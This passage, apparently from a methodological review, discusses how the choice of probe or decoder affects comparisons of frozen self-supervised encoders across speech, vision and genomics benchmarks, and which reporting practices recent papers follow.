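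Yang and colleagues plan to try several decoders with few labels, which makes training faster and magnifies the differences between encoders. This would test whether the ranking depends on the decoder when labels are scarce, but the ranking could differ with more labels.

A second objection is that more probes give researchers more chances to find one that favours their encoder. Suppose two encoders are equally good and someone compares them with five probes, using independent tests at the usual 95% level. The chance that encoder A appears significantly better with at least one probe is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%, compared with 2.5% for a single probe. Researchers should therefore choose the probe families before seeing the results, name one as the main comparison, and publish the results for all of them.

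It also helps if someone other than the encoder's developers trains the probes. In the hidden-data track of *SUPERB @ SLT 2022* (2022), entrants submitted their encoders, and the organisers trained every decoder with the same procedure and a preset range of learning rates. Organisers could train two decoders this way. Even a single fixed probe allows selection, because developers can try many encoder designs and keep the one that scores best with it.

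A leaderboard with several columns has no single winner. Many leaderboards combine different results into one ranking, but the order can depend on how they do it. Chen and colleagues scored systems on six measures. When they averaged the raw scores, the ranking depended on whether they first grouped the measures into three categories. They therefore averaged each system's ranks instead, which gave the same order for their seven baseline encoders with or without the grouping.

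A leaderboard could do something similar across probe families, or sort by one named family and show the others beside it. Readout model switching also gives one number for many probes, though someone still has to choose the probes. Any method should allow ties, so that readers aren't given an order that the data don't support. For example, in working out who is speaking when, Yang and colleagues found error rates of 5.53%, 5.62% and 5.75% for three large encoders, and their tests found no significant difference between any two of them.

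### What papers reported in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers report most of what a reader needs. CoRe's developers compared it with a caption-matching encoder under linear, MLP and attentive probes, and gave an interval for the lead under the attentive probe. In *GENEB*, Ledneva and colleagues name the probe, the metric and all five random seeds, and report results with one labelled example per class, ten per class and the full data. They also disclose that neither they nor their funders developed any of the 40 models they evaluated.

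Their main conclusions still come from logistic regression, but the MLP results in an appendix can help readers judge which conclusions would hold with a different probe. In comparisons with matched training data, two transformers beat the one available state-space model, the same kind of network as Mamba, by 0.131 and 0.149. No model gained more than 0.052 in the MLP check, so leads this large would probably remain with that probe. Pretraining on many species beat pretraining on human DNA alone by an average of only 0.018. Some pairs of models differed by more than that in their MLP gains, so it is more important to check this conclusion with a second probe.

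Speech papers more often use a single protocol. The baselines in the 2025 ML-SUPERB challenge all pass a learned mixture of the frozen encoder's layers to the same two-layer transformer, even though Shi and colleagues had compared several decoders for the previous version.

New benchmarks also follow SUPERB's model. *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Ali, Adupa and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 speech encoders and found that XLS-R, UniSpeech-SAT and WavLM Large consistently did best. Hurt and colleagues' results on the same task show that changing the decoder can halve the gap between two encoders, so the size of an encoder's lead is hard to interpret without knowing which decoder was used.

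In vision, k-NN, linear probing and fine-tuning remain the conventional protocols. Attentive probing is spreading, but new encoders, such as AIM, V-JEPA and CAPI, have often come with their own version of it. *Attention, Please!* notes that no unified evaluation of these probes existed before its own. Two papers that report "attentive" accuracy may therefore have used different probe families, so readers can't rank their encoders by comparing the two numbers.
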